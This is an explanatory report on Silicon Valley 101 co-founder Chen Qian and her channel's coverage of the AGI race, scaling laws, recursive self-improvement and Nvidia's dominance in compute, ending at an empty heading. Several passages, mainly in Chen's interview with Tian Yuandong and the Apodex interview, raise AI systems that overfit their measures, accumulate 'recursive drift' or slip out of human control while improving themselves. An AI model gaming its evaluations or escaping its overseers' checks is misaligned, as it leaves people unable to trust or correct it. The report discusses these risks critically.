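# Chen Qian and Silicon Valley 101 on the AGI race, scaling laws and computing power

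## Who is Chen Qian, and which of the channel's statements are hers?

Chen Qian (陈茜), or Qian Chen in English-language profiles, is a financial journalist and a co-founder of Silicon Valley 101 (硅谷101), a Chinese-language media company that works from Silicon Valley and uses the English name Valley101. The company makes a podcast and a video programme about technology and the businesses that grow out of it. Both have covered the companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

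Chen's background is in television. CES's *Qian Chen*, a speaker profile from the consumer-electronics show in Las Vegas, describes her as a former TV reporter for the business network CNBC with a master's degree in data journalism from Stanford. The Org's *Qian Chen*, an entry in a directory of company staff, adds a bachelor's degree from Syracuse University, earlier jobs at Phoenix TV and Wall Street Multimedia, and a bilingual post at CNBC Asia, where she hosted a financial segment that reached more than 100 million viewers. The Org lists her as chief operating officer of Silicon Valley 101, but also as still working for CNBC in a role that began in 2019. Neither profile is dated, but the CES description is probably more current, since directory entries tend to stay up after people leave the jobs listed.

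Chen has worked as a business reporter. Neither profile mentions AI research or engineering, so her authority on when AGI might arrive comes from interviewing the people building it.

The podcast began on 10 February 2020. Its first season, as listed in 硅谷101's *Episode Archive*, ranged from the negative price of American oil futures to legal cannabis farming. On 24 July 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT's release, it covered GPT-3, OpenAI's new language model, and predicted in a one-line description that the technology would have a deep influence for the next five to ten years or longer. The archive later grew to 247 episodes. When Valley101 (2025) invited its followers to an annual summit, it listed AI first among the fields it said it had been following, before robotics, autonomous driving, brain-computer interfaces, life sciences and Web3.

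### The audience

CES puts the audience of the two shows at over 3 million subscribers worldwide, again without a date. The company gave higher figures for the summit of 5 October 2025. It advertised "4M+ global subscribers" on the page for a startup contest (Valley101, 2025) and "nearly 4 million" on the contest's application form (Valley101, 2025). A fair reading is about four million in the autumn of 2025, but these are the company's own counts, and a total across platforms may include the same person several times.

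The contest page also claimed more than 10 million views per episode. That is hard to reconcile with the only play count that can be checked, which is 64,532 plays on the audio app Xiaoyuzhou (小宇宙) for a March 2026 podcast episode on Nvidia, about three weeks after its release. Xiaoyuzhou is one of many outlets and carries audio, so the two figures don't necessarily contradict each other. If the larger figure is accurate at all, it probably describes the most successful videos.

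The podcast's notes list Apple Podcasts, Spotify, six Chinese audio apps, a WeChat account, YouTube and the Chinese video site Bilibili. Mainland China blocks YouTube, and Spotify is not available there, while Bilibili and the six audio apps have their main audience there. The company is therefore publishing for both mainland listeners and Chinese speakers abroad.

The contest form describes these people as founders, investors and operators, but comments under the Nvidia episode suggest a wider audience. One listener, who claimed to be a migrant labourer and to understand almost none of the English, had heard every episode to the end. Another corrected a guest's terms for the two phases of running a language model, and several argued over whether the speakers should mix English into their Chinese at all. Sichuan University Library (2025) cited the channel's April 2023 video on the history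 of OpenAI in a set of teaching slides. Also in China, 李, 曾 and colleagues (2025) made podcasting about AI one of three case studies in the public value of podcasts in *对话的力量* ("The Power of Dialogue"), although they produced the work with Xiaoyuzhou, which has an interest in showing that podcasts are valuable.

Silicon Valley 101 reports on investors whose goodwill it also needs. The startup contest offered its winner an equity investment on the spot, and the company promoted its "deep connections" with leading venture funds. That does not make its reporting wrong, but it is a reason to look closely at how the channel treats the possibility that those investors are overpaying.

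### Who is speaking

CES lists two flagship shows, the podcast and the video programme, and the contest form adds a third, Web3 101. The podcast belongs to Hong Jun (泓君), another journalist. According to the show's own description, reproduced by the podcast directory Pod Engine, Hong Jun started it as a programme of in-depth interviews. The notes to the Nvidia episode, 硅谷101's *E230|1万亿收入预期背后* (2026) (roughly, "Behind the expected trillion in revenue"), credit Hong Jun as host, producer and founder of Silicon Valley 101, and do not mention Chen. Liu Yiming (刘一鸣) seems to host as well, judging by Pod Engine's summaries of episodes from April 2025, but those summaries look machine-made, and one lists He Bi as both host and guest.

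The video programme's presenter is harder to identify, because neither of Chen's profiles names one. Her years in television make her the most likely candidate, but this is an inference. A video with the company's name on it may well be one of Hong Jun's interviews, because the podcast is also filmed and published on YouTube and Bilibili as 硅谷101播客 ("Silicon Valley 101 Podcast").

On its website, 硅谷101 also tagged a November 2023 podcast episode about the turmoil at OpenAI with Chen's name, along with those of Zhou Hengxing (周恒星) and Tao Fangbo (陶芳波). The tags don't give roles, but other episodes in 硅谷101's *Episode Archive* are tagged with their guests' names. An episode from March 2024 is tagged with the name of Tian Yuandong (田渊栋), an AI researcher at Meta, and another with that of Xu Wu (徐梧), who came to discuss Apple's Vision Pro headset. This pattern suggests that Chen spoke in the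 OpenAI episode and somebody else hosted it. Even if so, the tags don't show which of the episode's opinions were hers.

This report treats a view as Chen's own when she states it under her name, in a video's narration, an article or a recorded remark. Episodes hosted by Hong Jun or Liu Yiming are her colleagues' work, although Chen's company published them. The report attributes guests' statements, such as those of the venture investor and three AI company heads in the Nvidia episode, to the guests themselves, because an interviewer doesn't necessarily agree with them. Titles and one-line descriptions usually have no named author, so the report attributes them to the channel rather than to any one person.

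The kind of text matters as much as the speaker. A transcript or script shows who said what, and with which reservations. Show notes give names and timed headings, but a heading, such as the one in the Nvidia notes about how long GPUs last, doesn't identify a speaker, and a title may be little more than an advertisement. Summaries by directories and aggregators deserve the least trust, as the conflicting descriptions of He Bi suggest. The evidence about the podcast is fairly weak, with complete show notes for the Nvidia episode and only titles, tags and one-line descriptions for the others. None of it is a full text of anything Chen narrated.

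### The vocabulary of the race

AGI has no agreed test. OpenAI's charter defines it as autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Other definitions require human-level performance on any intellectual task, and some include physical work. A forecast of AGI "within five years" means little unless the speaker specifies which definition they are using.

Large language models are the leading candidates to become AGI. Given some text, such a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The model has billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, it processes a huge amount of text, and after each batch an algorithm slightly adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next. Later stages train the model to act as an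 assistant that follows instructions. A reasoning model gets further training, much of it on problems with checkable answers, and learns to work through intermediate steps before giving a final answer.

All of this takes compute, the field's word for computing power. A common estimate is that pre-training takes six operations per parameter for each token of training text. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its pre-training took roughly 3 × 10²³ additions and multiplications. Ordinary processors are too slow for this, so AI companies use GPUs (graphics processing units), which were first used to draw video games and can perform many simple calculations at once. Nvidia is the main supplier of GPUs.

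Inference is running a finished model to answer requests. The model first reads the user's text (prefill), then writes its reply token by token (decode). A company pays for pre-training once per model but pays for inference with every request, and a reasoning model raises that bill because its intermediate steps are tokens too.

Capital spending is money a company puts into assets meant to last for years, which in this field are mostly data centres and the chips inside them. The company pays up front but spreads the cost in its profit figures over the years it expects the asset to be useful, so it can look healthy while spending far more than it earns. How long a GPU stays useful therefore matters for reported profits as well as for engineering.

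### Scaling laws

Companies have been willing to commit such sums in advance partly because of a pattern described by a team at OpenAI. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained many models of different sizes, with different amounts of text and compute, and measured how well each predicted text it had not seen. The error fell along a smooth curve, called a power law, as any of the three quantities grew, provided the other two did not limit the improvement. CoRecursive, a software podcast, covers the finding under the heading "Why Throwing GPUs at It Just Worked".

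For compute, with the budget divided well between model size and data, the relation is approximately

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

C is the compute used in training, C₀ is a constant fitted to the measurements, and L is the error, or loss. The penalty for each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower probability means a larger penalty. L is the average penalty over a long text. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

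If a laboratory multiplies its compute by ten, the constant cancels and the ratio of the new loss to the old is 10^−0.05, or about 0.89. The loss therefore falls by about 11%. A second tenfold increase cuts the remaining loss by another 11%, so a hundredfold increase cuts it by about 21% in total. To halve the loss, the laboratory would need about a million (2²⁰) times as much compute.

These returns are poor in one sense, but the loss is a logarithm, so small changes in it matter a lot. A loss of 3.0 means that the model's average uncertainty is equivalent to a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Cutting the loss by 11% reduces that number to between 14 and 15. The curve was also predictable, which was more important for the people paying. A laboratory could train a few small models, draw a line through their results and estimate the loss of a much larger model before buying the chips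 for it.

The curve relates compute to how well a model predicts text. It doesn't give a date for AGI or describe abilities. It also doesn't show which loss would correspond to writing a sound legal brief or doing original research, and people who accept the same curve can disagree completely about that. Kaplan and colleagues also noted that the trend must flatten before the loss reaches zero. Their formula is now historical and covers only pre-training. It predates reasoning models, which opened a second way to turn compute into better answers.

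Part of the 2020 advice did not last long. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended using most of any extra compute for a bigger model, so that ten times the compute meant about 5.5 times the parameters and 1.8 times the text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) found that the two should grow in equal proportion, by a little over three times each. Their team at DeepMind demonstrated this with Chinchilla, a model of 70 billion parameters. It outperformed DeepMind's Gopher, a model four times its size, with the same training compute because it was trained on more than four times as much text.

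## How does the channel explain AI progress, and does it believe AGI is near?

GPT-3 was the first model to show a wide public what scaling could achieve. OpenAI published it in May 2020, four months after Kaplan and colleagues described the scaling curve. Within two months, Silicon Valley 101 (硅谷101) released a podcast episode that called GPT-3 "another milestone breakthrough" in its title. The episode predicted that GPT-3 would have a long and deep influence, which looks right six years later, but it did not predict AGI. The listing does not name a presenter.

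### From GPT-3 to Sora

硅谷101 was still using GPT-3 as a yardstick in September 2025, five years after its release. It claimed in the title of an episode on open-source robot models that robotics was nearing its "GPT-3 moment". GPT-3 could translate, answer questions and write simple code without separate training for each task, but few ordinary people used it. The analogy is presumably that robots were about to get one general model in place of many specialised ones, but that their equivalent of ChatGPT was still to come.

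硅谷101's *对话叶奇意*, an interview published in July 2026, described Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, as the next Chinese open model to shock Silicon Valley after the "DeepSeek moment" of early 2025. It repeated the label "Kimi Moment" because K3 came close to the best closed models on some benchmarks and even passed a few. This makes for a lively story, but such moments mark when people notice progress, and progress itself is much smoother. People who learn about AI this way will tend to mistake a quiet half-year for a stall.

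GPT-4 came out in March 2023, a month before the channel's video on the history of OpenAI. Judging by their titles, many of the podcast's AI episodes the following winter were about what people could do with the new models. In January 2024 a guest, Zuo Siqi (左斯琦), drew on 1,100 hours of use to explain how to study with ChatGPT. The next month OpenAI announced Sora, which generates video from a written description, and eight days later the podcast released an episode tagged "Sora". 硅谷101 gave the episode a deflating title, "We used 10 AI tools, and in the end went back to the stock library". The tools included Runway, Pika and Midjourney but not Sora, which OpenAI had not yet released to the public. The description of a June 2025 episode on AI in Japanese animation took a similar line, listing cost, stability and ethics as unsolved problems.

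The podcast's interview with Tian Yuandong, then at Meta, followed in March 2024 under a title about "the world changed by the Transformer" and humanity's ambition for AGI. The Transformer is the network design behind nearly all large language models, in which each token draws on information from the tokens before it. The episode's tags also include synthetic data, which is training material that models produce themselves. This matters for scaling because if text has to grow in step with model size, as Hoffmann and colleagues found, laboratories will eventually run short of human writing and need another supply. In a one-line description more modest than the title, the channel said all of Tian's research answered the question of how neural networks work.

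### The sword-holder

硅谷101 gave its most dramatic image of the stakes in an episode on OpenAI's leadership crisis, published on 22 November 2023. On 17 November OpenAI's board had dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, with the support of Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist and a board member. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Sutskever publicly regretted his part, and within five days Altman was on his way back. The episode's title presented the crisis as a contest between two Silicon Valley forces and called Sutskever the "sword-holder" (执剑人). According to its description, the episode would tell the story from his side, as the man widely thought to have played the decisive part.

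The sword-holder comes from Liu Cixin's *The Three-Body Problem* and its sequels, probably the best-known Chinese science fiction of the century. In the novels, a far more advanced civilisation, the Trisolarans, sets out to take the Earth. Humanity cannot win a war, but it discovers that the universe is full of hidden civilisations that destroy any world whose position becomes known. It therefore builds a transmitter that can reveal where the Trisolarans live. Using it would also expose the Earth, so the threat is mutual destruction. One person, the sword-holder, controls the transmitter.

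The arrangement works only while the enemy believes this person would use it. Luo Ji, the first sword-holder, convinces them for half a century. His successor, Cheng Xin, is kinder and more popular. The Trisolarans attack within minutes of the handover, and she cannot bring herself to act.

A Chinese audience would have understood at once that the episode's title was about the survival of humanity, not a boardroom quarrel. The comparison gives Sutskever a terrible power, held on behalf of everyone without their consent. It is also uncomfortable for advocates of caution, because in the novels the disaster follows from hesitation. Sutskever changed his mind within days, which makes him look more like Cheng Xin than Luo Ji.

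But the image overstates the power of OpenAI's board. The board could dismiss Altman, but it could not stop the staff from building the same systems elsewhere, and Microsoft had offered to hire them. A month later, in a calmer episode on OpenAI's governance, the podcast suggested Wikipedia's structure as a model for choosing directors more openly.

The episode's tags include Chen's name, but that doesn't show the phrase is hers. A person can also find the comparison apt without believing that AGI is close.

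### Chen's questions to Tian Yuandong

Chen's own words appear in a June 2026 interview with Tian, which the channel adapted from one of its videos. By then Tian had left Meta and co-founded Recursive Superintelligence with seven others. The laboratory had raised $650 million at a valuation of $4.65 billion without a product. The channel published the text on its account at the portal NetEase, as 网易's *46.5亿估值的RSI新旅途、AI自进化、职场“蒸馏”与当代生存法则* (2026), and it appeared a day later on the business site Huxiu, as 虎嗅网's *田渊栋加盟RSI实验室* (2026). Chen's name appears before each question, which confirms that she presents at least some of the videos.

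The company is betting on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves part of the process that produces AI, and the improved system then does the same. Chen contrasted this with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, where people usually design the models, collect the data and check the results. Tian replied that people are slow because they have to eat and sleep. He said AI would first take over the tedious parts of research, and he hoped it would later find new ideas by itself.

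Chen then asked whether a system like this would become more capable or merely overfit, which means doing better on a particular measure without getting better at what it is supposed to measure. Tian said he hoped for real ability, and described a progression from undergraduate work to that of a doctoral student and then a researcher. He saw benchmarks as only a means to that end, but he did not offer a way to tell real ability from overfitting.

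She then asked who would check the AI's judgments if AI both designed the experiments and judged the results. Tian answered that people still could, because AI did not yet meet human standards of evaluation. Later, he thought, many questions, such as how best to organise a program, would have no single right answer, and people would have to ask whether the final product was useful. That test can miss flaws, because a product can be useful for a long time before anyone discovers what is wrong with it.

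Chen also asked how to distinguish results "beyond human expectation" from loss of control. Tian's answer was interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. If researchers can see what a model has discovered, and how, they can tell whether it has found something new or is out of control. He added that interpretability might show early on whether a training run, which may occupy tens of thousands of GPUs, is going well. Both uses rely heavily on a young science that cannot yet explain most of what a large model does.

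Chen quoted to Tian his earlier view that interpretability is necessary whether scaling succeeds or fails. If it succeeds, people must make sure that a superintelligence does no harm, and if it fails, they need to know why the models break down. Tian's view leaves open whether scaling will succeed.

In its summary above the interview, 虎嗅网 attributed a firmer view to Tian. It said he believes that scaling by adding more compute is unsustainable, that new model designs will matter more, and that self-improvement has reached only level one or two out of ten. The summary is weaker evidence than his own words. Tian also has a stake in this view, because his company needs investors to believe that the large laboratories' approach will stop working.

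### Has scaling slowed?

"Unsustainable" could mean that the curve has stopped working or that it has become too expensive to follow. People often confuse the two, and did so in late 2024, when The Information reported that OpenAI's latest models were falling short of the company's hopes and Bloomberg published a similar story about Google's Gemini. *Scaling realities*, a post from that time in the newsletter Interconnects, argued that scaling still worked technically while users saw slower improvement. Each further step down the curve takes ten times the compute, so the curve can hold perfectly even when customers no longer notice the improvement and the expense has become a concern.

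By then the laboratories had a second method, reinforcement learning, which OpenAI had used to train its first reasoning model, o1, released in September 2024. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and an algorithm strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This gave companies two new uses for compute, doing more of this training and letting the finished model think for longer.

The argument that reinforcement learning scales poorly starts from OpenAI's charts of o1's scores on AIME, an American mathematics competition. Giving the model 100 times more compute per answer raised its score from roughly 20% to 80%, or about 30 points for each tenfold increase. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute added only about 15 points, so the same 60-point gain would need 10,000 times more training compute. A laboratory can afford that while it spends very little on this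 kind of training, but not once it spends about as much on it as on pre-training. If most of the gain comes from longer thinking instead, the company pays for it again with every request.

There are two good replies to this argument. First, a lab can let a model think at length, keep the answers that pass a check, and train the next model on them, which turns a recurring cost into a one-time cost. Second, comparisons between released models reflect changes in the underlying model, later training and test settings all at once, so a slope taken from a few charts is weak evidence for a general law. The argument still gives a reason to expect rising costs, but it doesn't establish a ceiling.

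Silicon Valley 101 approached these questions mainly through agents, models that carry out tasks with tools. In July 2025 the podcast, 硅谷101, published an episode that tested ChatGPT Agent and discussed reinforcement learning. Its title advertised a discussion of the "AGI turning point", but its description added a reservation by mentioning the technical challenges on the way to a "superintelligence moment". OpenAI released GPT-5 two weeks later, but the podcast's August episodes were about tokenised shares, sportswear brands and gene editing, though the video programme chooses its own subjects. In September the podcast returned to agents and asked how startups could survive the high cost of inference.

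GPT-5 disappointed many people, and The Information published an article headlined *GPT-5 Ushers In AI's 'Trough of Disillusionment'*. Greg Brockman, who as OpenAI's president was hardly neutral, took the opposite view in Latent Space's *Greg Brockman on OpenAI's Road to AGI*. The show notes list "why reinforcement learning is still scaling" among the topics.

Part of the trouble was how OpenAI delivered the model. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted the business professor Ethan Mollick, who pointed out that people who asked "GPT-5" a question sometimes got the best AI available and sometimes one of the worst. At its highest setting GPT-5 led one independent ranking, but at its lowest it came below the older GPT-4.1, so many users were judging the most advanced AI by a weaker model.

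The pessimism had passed by January 2026, when Willison wrote that GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Opus 4.5, both from late 2025, felt like an inflection point because their incremental improvements had suddenly brought many harder coding problems within reach.

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) reported that people could solve every environment in the reasoning test of the same name, while the best models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Mowshowitz reported a score of 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

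Progress was not ending in late 2024, even if reports from that time could be read that way. But the scores don't show how much of the gain came from pre-training, reinforcement learning, longer thinking or better methods, so they don't refute the view in Huxiu's summary that compute alone is not enough. The channel's sources had better reason to question one approach than they would have had to predict a halt.

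### Six months to self-improvement

The nearest thing to an imminent date comes from two guests whom Chen's colleague Hong Jun interviewed in July 2026. Simon Du (杜少雷) and Beibin Li are the chief scientists of Apodex, an AI company that the entrepreneur Chen Tianqiao (陈天桥) funds and leads. According to the channel's introduction to the transcript, published on the technology site TMTPost (钛媒体) as *最快半年AI跑通自进化？*, they predict that AI could complete one full loop of self-improvement in as little as six months, which would be January 2027.

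In the loop Li described, a model finds a problem, sets itself questions, answers them and trains on the results. The loop is recursive because each round starts from a higher level than the last. In Li's view, this became realistic because models can now work for a long time without supervision.

Hong Jun supported the point with figures from Anthropic on the longest tasks a model could complete, measured by how long they would take a human. Claude 3 Opus could complete tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, Claude 3.7 Sonnet an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 twelve hours a year after that. Hong Jun said this was faster than Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years. Li agreed and said the commonly accepted rate was a doubling every seven months.

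The two rates don't match. Going from four minutes to twelve hours in two years is a 180-fold increase, or about one doubling every three months. At Li's rate, four minutes would have grown to only about 43 minutes over the same period. Both rates are far faster than Moore's law, but forecasts that extend them will soon differ greatly. Researchers also usually measure task length at a 50% success rate, and a system that fails half the time is poorly suited to running its own development.

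Hong Jun raised that kind of worry, calling it "recursive drift". A model may reach a right answer by faulty reasoning, train on it, and pass the fault on to its successor, where it accumulates. Li thought the problem was easiest to manage in programming, where tests can check the work, but admitted that loose tests let wrong solutions through and strict ones penalize correct solutions. Du added that mathematicians can use Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. For questions without a definite answer, Apodex has one agent check another's work and compares several independent attempts.

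The forecast depends on how far such checking can extend beyond code and mathematics. Apodex sells verification, so its scientists have a reason to call it the key. Even if they are right about January, one completed loop is much less than continuous, reliable self-improvement, and neither is the same as AGI. The introduction treats such self-improvement as a further step.

### Does Chen think AGI is near?

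Chen has not given a date for AGI, or endorsed or rejected a guest's date, in any statement found so far. When she questions Tian about his company and its methods, she neither offers a date nor asks for one. She presses him instead on whether the gains are real and who will stay in control. A careful reporter could ask these questions whether she expected AGI next year or in thirty years.

The channel passes on the laboratories' warnings with little discussion of whether they are right. According to the introduction to the interview on 网易, Anthropic asked leading laboratories to prepare a coordinated, verifiable way of slowing down when AI begins to speed up its own improvement. According to the version on 虎嗅网, Anthropic called for a worldwide pause in AI development, a far more alarming request. The introduction to Hong Jun's July podcast is closer to the first version, mentioning a mechanism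 for slowing or pausing. The milder account is probably accurate. Both versions of the warning concern self-improvement, and neither gives a date for AGI.

Titles aren't enough to tell whether the channel believes AGI is near. The title of the interview about Kimi K3 includes "AGI faith", but it also names the founder of Moonshot and two generations of Chinese AI, and the faith may well be theirs.

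By September 2026, some Chinese commentators thought AGI had already arrived. *GPT-6 发布后，OpenAI 又自曝「外星思维」，AGI 真的来了？* (2026), by the technology site ifanr (爱范儿), describes how such claims filled social media after OpenAI released GPT-6, while other people called them hasty. Both groups were judging the same model, so a date from Chen would mean little without her definition of AGI, and there is no record of her giving one.

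## How does it explain Nvidia's lead and the shortage of computing power?

Bigger pre-training runs, reinforcement learning and longer thinking all need more compute, and Nvidia sells most of the chips that supply it. Silicon Valley 101 (硅谷101) explains Nvidia's position, and what could weaken it, in the podcast episode *E230|1万亿收入预期背后* (2026). Hong Jun, the host and producer, recorded it in March 2026 during GTC, Nvidia's annual conference. No known script or article gives Chen's own view of Nvidia or its rivals.

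The guests were Zhang Lu (张璐), who runs the venture firm Fusion Fund; Mark Ren, a former Nvidia research director who founded Agentrys; Zhibin Xiao, the head of ZFLOW AI; and Alex Yeh, the head of GMI Cloud, which rents out GPUs. None represented Google or AMD, Nvidia's main rivals. This report relies only on the headings in the show notes, so few of the episode's conclusions can be tied to one guest.

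### The trillion dollars

The episode starts with a forecast that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made in the conference's opening speech. According to 華爾街見聞 (2026), a Chinese financial news site, Huang said that a year earlier he had seen $500 billion of demand through 2026, and that he now saw at least $1 trillion through 2027. He expected Nvidia to run short of supply. The forecast covers two generations of chips, Blackwell and its successor, Vera Rubin.

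Dolphin Research's *NVDA GTC* (2026) interpreted the trillion in the episode's title as combined data-centre revenue for 2025, 2026 and 2027, and noted that analysts had already assumed more in their models. The title could easily be read as referring to a single year's income.

So far the forecast looks safe. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, about twice the figure for a year earlier. Data centres brought in 93% of it, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026), and the company expected about $130 billion in the next quarter. If data centres keep that share, they would bring in about $121 billion a quarter, or $480 billion over 2027 with no further growth. They brought in about $190 billion in 2025 and should bring in roughly $390 billion in 2026, so the three-year total would be slightly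 more than $1 trillion. That total includes some older chips that Huang's figure leaves out, but it also assumes that revenue stops growing immediately, when it had just risen 20% in three months.

### Why inference drives demand

According to an early heading, inference is a key source of Nvidia's revenue. Agents increase demand for inference by making many more requests. An agent that takes 50 steps and rereads 20,000 tokens of notes at each step processes a million tokens for a single task, though software can store and reuse some of that work. Two headings mention OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became popular in early 2026, and according to one of them, it set off a jump in token use.

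But a later heading on who rents GPUs lists model training first, ahead of video generation, coding and OpenClaw, so training is still a source of demand. Nvidia also has a reason to talk about inference, because it suggests that customers already have paying users, whereas training is done in the hope of future ones. Fudan University's *Embracing the “Inflection Point* (2026) observed the same change of emphasis across the whole conference.

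Huang's case for buying new chips is that power limits every data centre, so the number of tokens it can sell depends on how many it gets from each watt. The episode's notes repeat Nvidia's figures for a Vera Rubin rack, which are 10 times Blackwell's inference efficiency and 35 times its tokens per watt. The notes don't explain why two such similar measures differ so much. The higher figure probably depends on a second kind of chip, designed by the company Groq, that Nvidia has built into the new system.

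Groq's chip suits decode, the phase in which a model generates its reply. The hardware must reread the model's parameters from memory for each new token, so memory speed matters more than arithmetic speed. ShanghaiTech University lists 288 gigabytes of memory for the Rubin GPU, which the chip can read at 22 terabytes a second, so reading all of it takes about 13 milliseconds. Groq's chip reads at 150 terabytes a second but holds only 500 megabytes, so it would take 576 of them to match one Rubin GPU's capacity. Neither design is best at everything, which fits another of the episode's headings, that future data centres will mix several kinds of chip and that optimising the whole system will matter more than optimising any single chip.

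### Why money can't quickly fix packaging

According to the episode, the biggest bottleneck in the supply chain is CoWoS ("chip on wafer on substrate"), a packaging method of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips. It mounts the processor and stacks of memory side by side on a thin layer with thousands of tiny wires running between them. According to ShanghaiTech University, the memory in Rubin has a connection 2,048 bits wide, twice the previous width. An ordinary circuit board has no room for so many wires.

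The packages are getting bigger too. The version of CoWoS used in Rubin allows packages of up to about 4,700 square millimetres, which is 5.5 times the largest area a chip-printing machine can expose at once (about 858 square millimetres). A standard 30-centimetre wafer has room for fewer than 15 packages of that size, so TSMC can process more wafers and still deliver fewer packages.

According to the heading, money can't shorten hardware cycles. The usual reasons are that a new plant takes years to build, the specialised machines have long waiting lists, and engineers need months to get enough working chip packages out of a new line. One bad connection can ruin a package that contains a good processor and expensive memory.

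Not everyone saw packaging as the main bottleneck. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, said in the same month that packaging had been the limit a few years earlier, followed by power and then data centres, LongPort reported. Huang told an interviewer that he wasn't worried about CoWoS, according to the Taiwanese financial site cnyes. In April he went further, saying that no bottleneck lasts more than two or three years, according to *YouTube Research* (2026), a set of notes on his interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

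Huang and the episode may both be right. The period his forecast covered ended 21 months after he made it, so a two-year bottleneck would outlast it. Nvidia's revenue has since doubled from a year earlier, which suggests that packaging slowed its growth but came nowhere near stopping it.

### From CUDA to the supply chain

For years the standard explanation of Nvidia's lead was CUDA, the 20-year-old software that lets programmers use its GPUs for general calculation. The large number of installed GPUs attracts developers, whose programs create new uses for GPUs and so lead to more sales. A customer who changes supplier has to rewrite and retune software that already works.

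According to the episode, this advantage now covers the whole infrastructure of a data centre. Nvidia presented seven new chips at GTC, including processors, network chips and the switch that connects the GPUs in a rack. A rival with a fast processor would still have to match the other parts. According to one heading, Nvidia was able to launch the chips together because it uses coding agents throughout the company.

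Another heading names execution and the supply chain as Nvidia's real protection. In his April interview, Huang said suppliers expand capacity for him because they know he can sell what they make. Other companies have to compete for whatever packaging and memory Nvidia has not reserved. The shortage limits sales for both Nvidia and its rivals, but probably hurts the rivals more.

In Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, Patel stresses a different advantage. He argues that the largest gains come from designing models, software and chips together. For example, he says the Chinese company DeepSeek divided its model into parts sized for Nvidia's Hopper chips, so Google's chips run it poorly. If he is right, some of Nvidia's advantage is built into the models and would remain even if someone replaced CUDA.

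### Where Nvidia is vulnerable

Nvidia's strongest rival in the episode is Google's TPU (tensor processing unit), a chip built specifically for AI. One heading praises Google's systems but still favours Nvidia. Later evidence is somewhat more favourable to Google. Ibarra, Quilici and Shan (2026) reported in *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* that TPUs delivered up to 50% better performance per dollar in inference. They expected Anthropic to use more TPUs than Google DeepMind by 2029. In November a SemiAnalysis headline called the TPU a viable alternative to Nvidia's CUDA.

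If the gap really is 50%, Nvidia could close it by cutting its prices by a third. Excluding research and overheads, its costs are about 25% of its sales, so its gross margin would fall from 75% to about 62%. That would hurt, but it would still be a higher margin than most manufacturers earn, so a cheaper rival threatens Nvidia's profits more than its survival.

Huang gave a weaker answer when Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that Google and Anthropic had trained two of the three leading models on TPUs. He replied that Nvidia's chips reach a larger market because they also handle molecular simulation, fluid dynamics and much else. This is true, but data centres bring in 93% of Nvidia's revenue, and their recent growth comes mostly from AI.

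The episode also mentions specialised industries, private installations and edge computing (running models on devices such as phones, cars or factory machines). A hospital that runs a small model on its own server, for example, doesn't need a rack of 72 GPUs. Such customers could move part of the inference market away from large data centres, even if no single rival beats Nvidia.

Someone in the audience asked whether coding agents would weaken CUDA's hold, but the answer isn't in the notes. Agents can already translate a lot of code from one system to another, which directly reduces the work of switching. Making the translated code run fast is harder. Similarly, according to another heading in the notes, Nvidia's chip design model, ChipNeMo, can write hardware code, but optimisation is difficult. Agents have improved a great deal since March, so this is probably the most dated part of the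 episode. Agents also help Nvidia design chips, so their net effect on its lead is unclear.

### Power, parts and old chips

The last 20 minutes are about running data centres. Yeh was the only cloud operator among the guests, so the views are almost certainly his. According to the headings, companies are generating their own electricity and installing prefabricated containers to open sites sooner, because a new grid connection can take years. The podcast had already offered six ways around the power shortage in a November 2025 episode on cryptocurrency miners, according to 硅谷101's archive. Miners are relevant because their sites have large power connections. Huang prefers making better use of the existing grid. He told his interviewer that it runs at around 60% of its peak most of the time, so data centres could use the spare capacity if they agreed to slow down when the grid is under strain.

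Besides GPUs, other core data-centre components were in short supply, according to another heading, and one listener was amused to hear that "even" Intel's processors were out of stock. Another listener commented at almost the same point in the recording that there would be no relief even by the end of 2027. This reads like a paraphrase of Yeh, but it could be the listener's own opinion.

The most consequential claim, made in a heading near the end, is that GPUs last longer than the capital markets estimate. Suppose a chip costs $40,000 and earns $10,000 a year after electricity and staff. Spread over three years, the cost is about $13,300 a year, so the owner reports an annual loss of about $3,300. Spread over six years, it is about $6,700 a year, and the owner reports a profit of about $3,300, even though the chip and the cash are the same. A longer life also makes it easier to borrow against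 the chips, so Yeh's company gains if investors believe him.

The claim has some support from Nvidia, which said at GTC that cloud prices for its Ampere chips, launched six years earlier, were rising, according to Dolphin Research. But Nvidia also benefits from this argument, and a rising price during a shortage mostly shows that customers can't get anything newer. The claim also fits badly with Nvidia's other figures. If power is the limit and a new rack produces 35 times as many tokens per watt as Blackwell, which is itself newer than Ampere, an operator should want to replace old chips as soon as possible. A six-year useful life is plausible while the shortage lasts. Anyone relying on it is betting that supply won't catch up, or that demand will grow fast enough to keep even inefficient chips busy.

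### What companies in China can get

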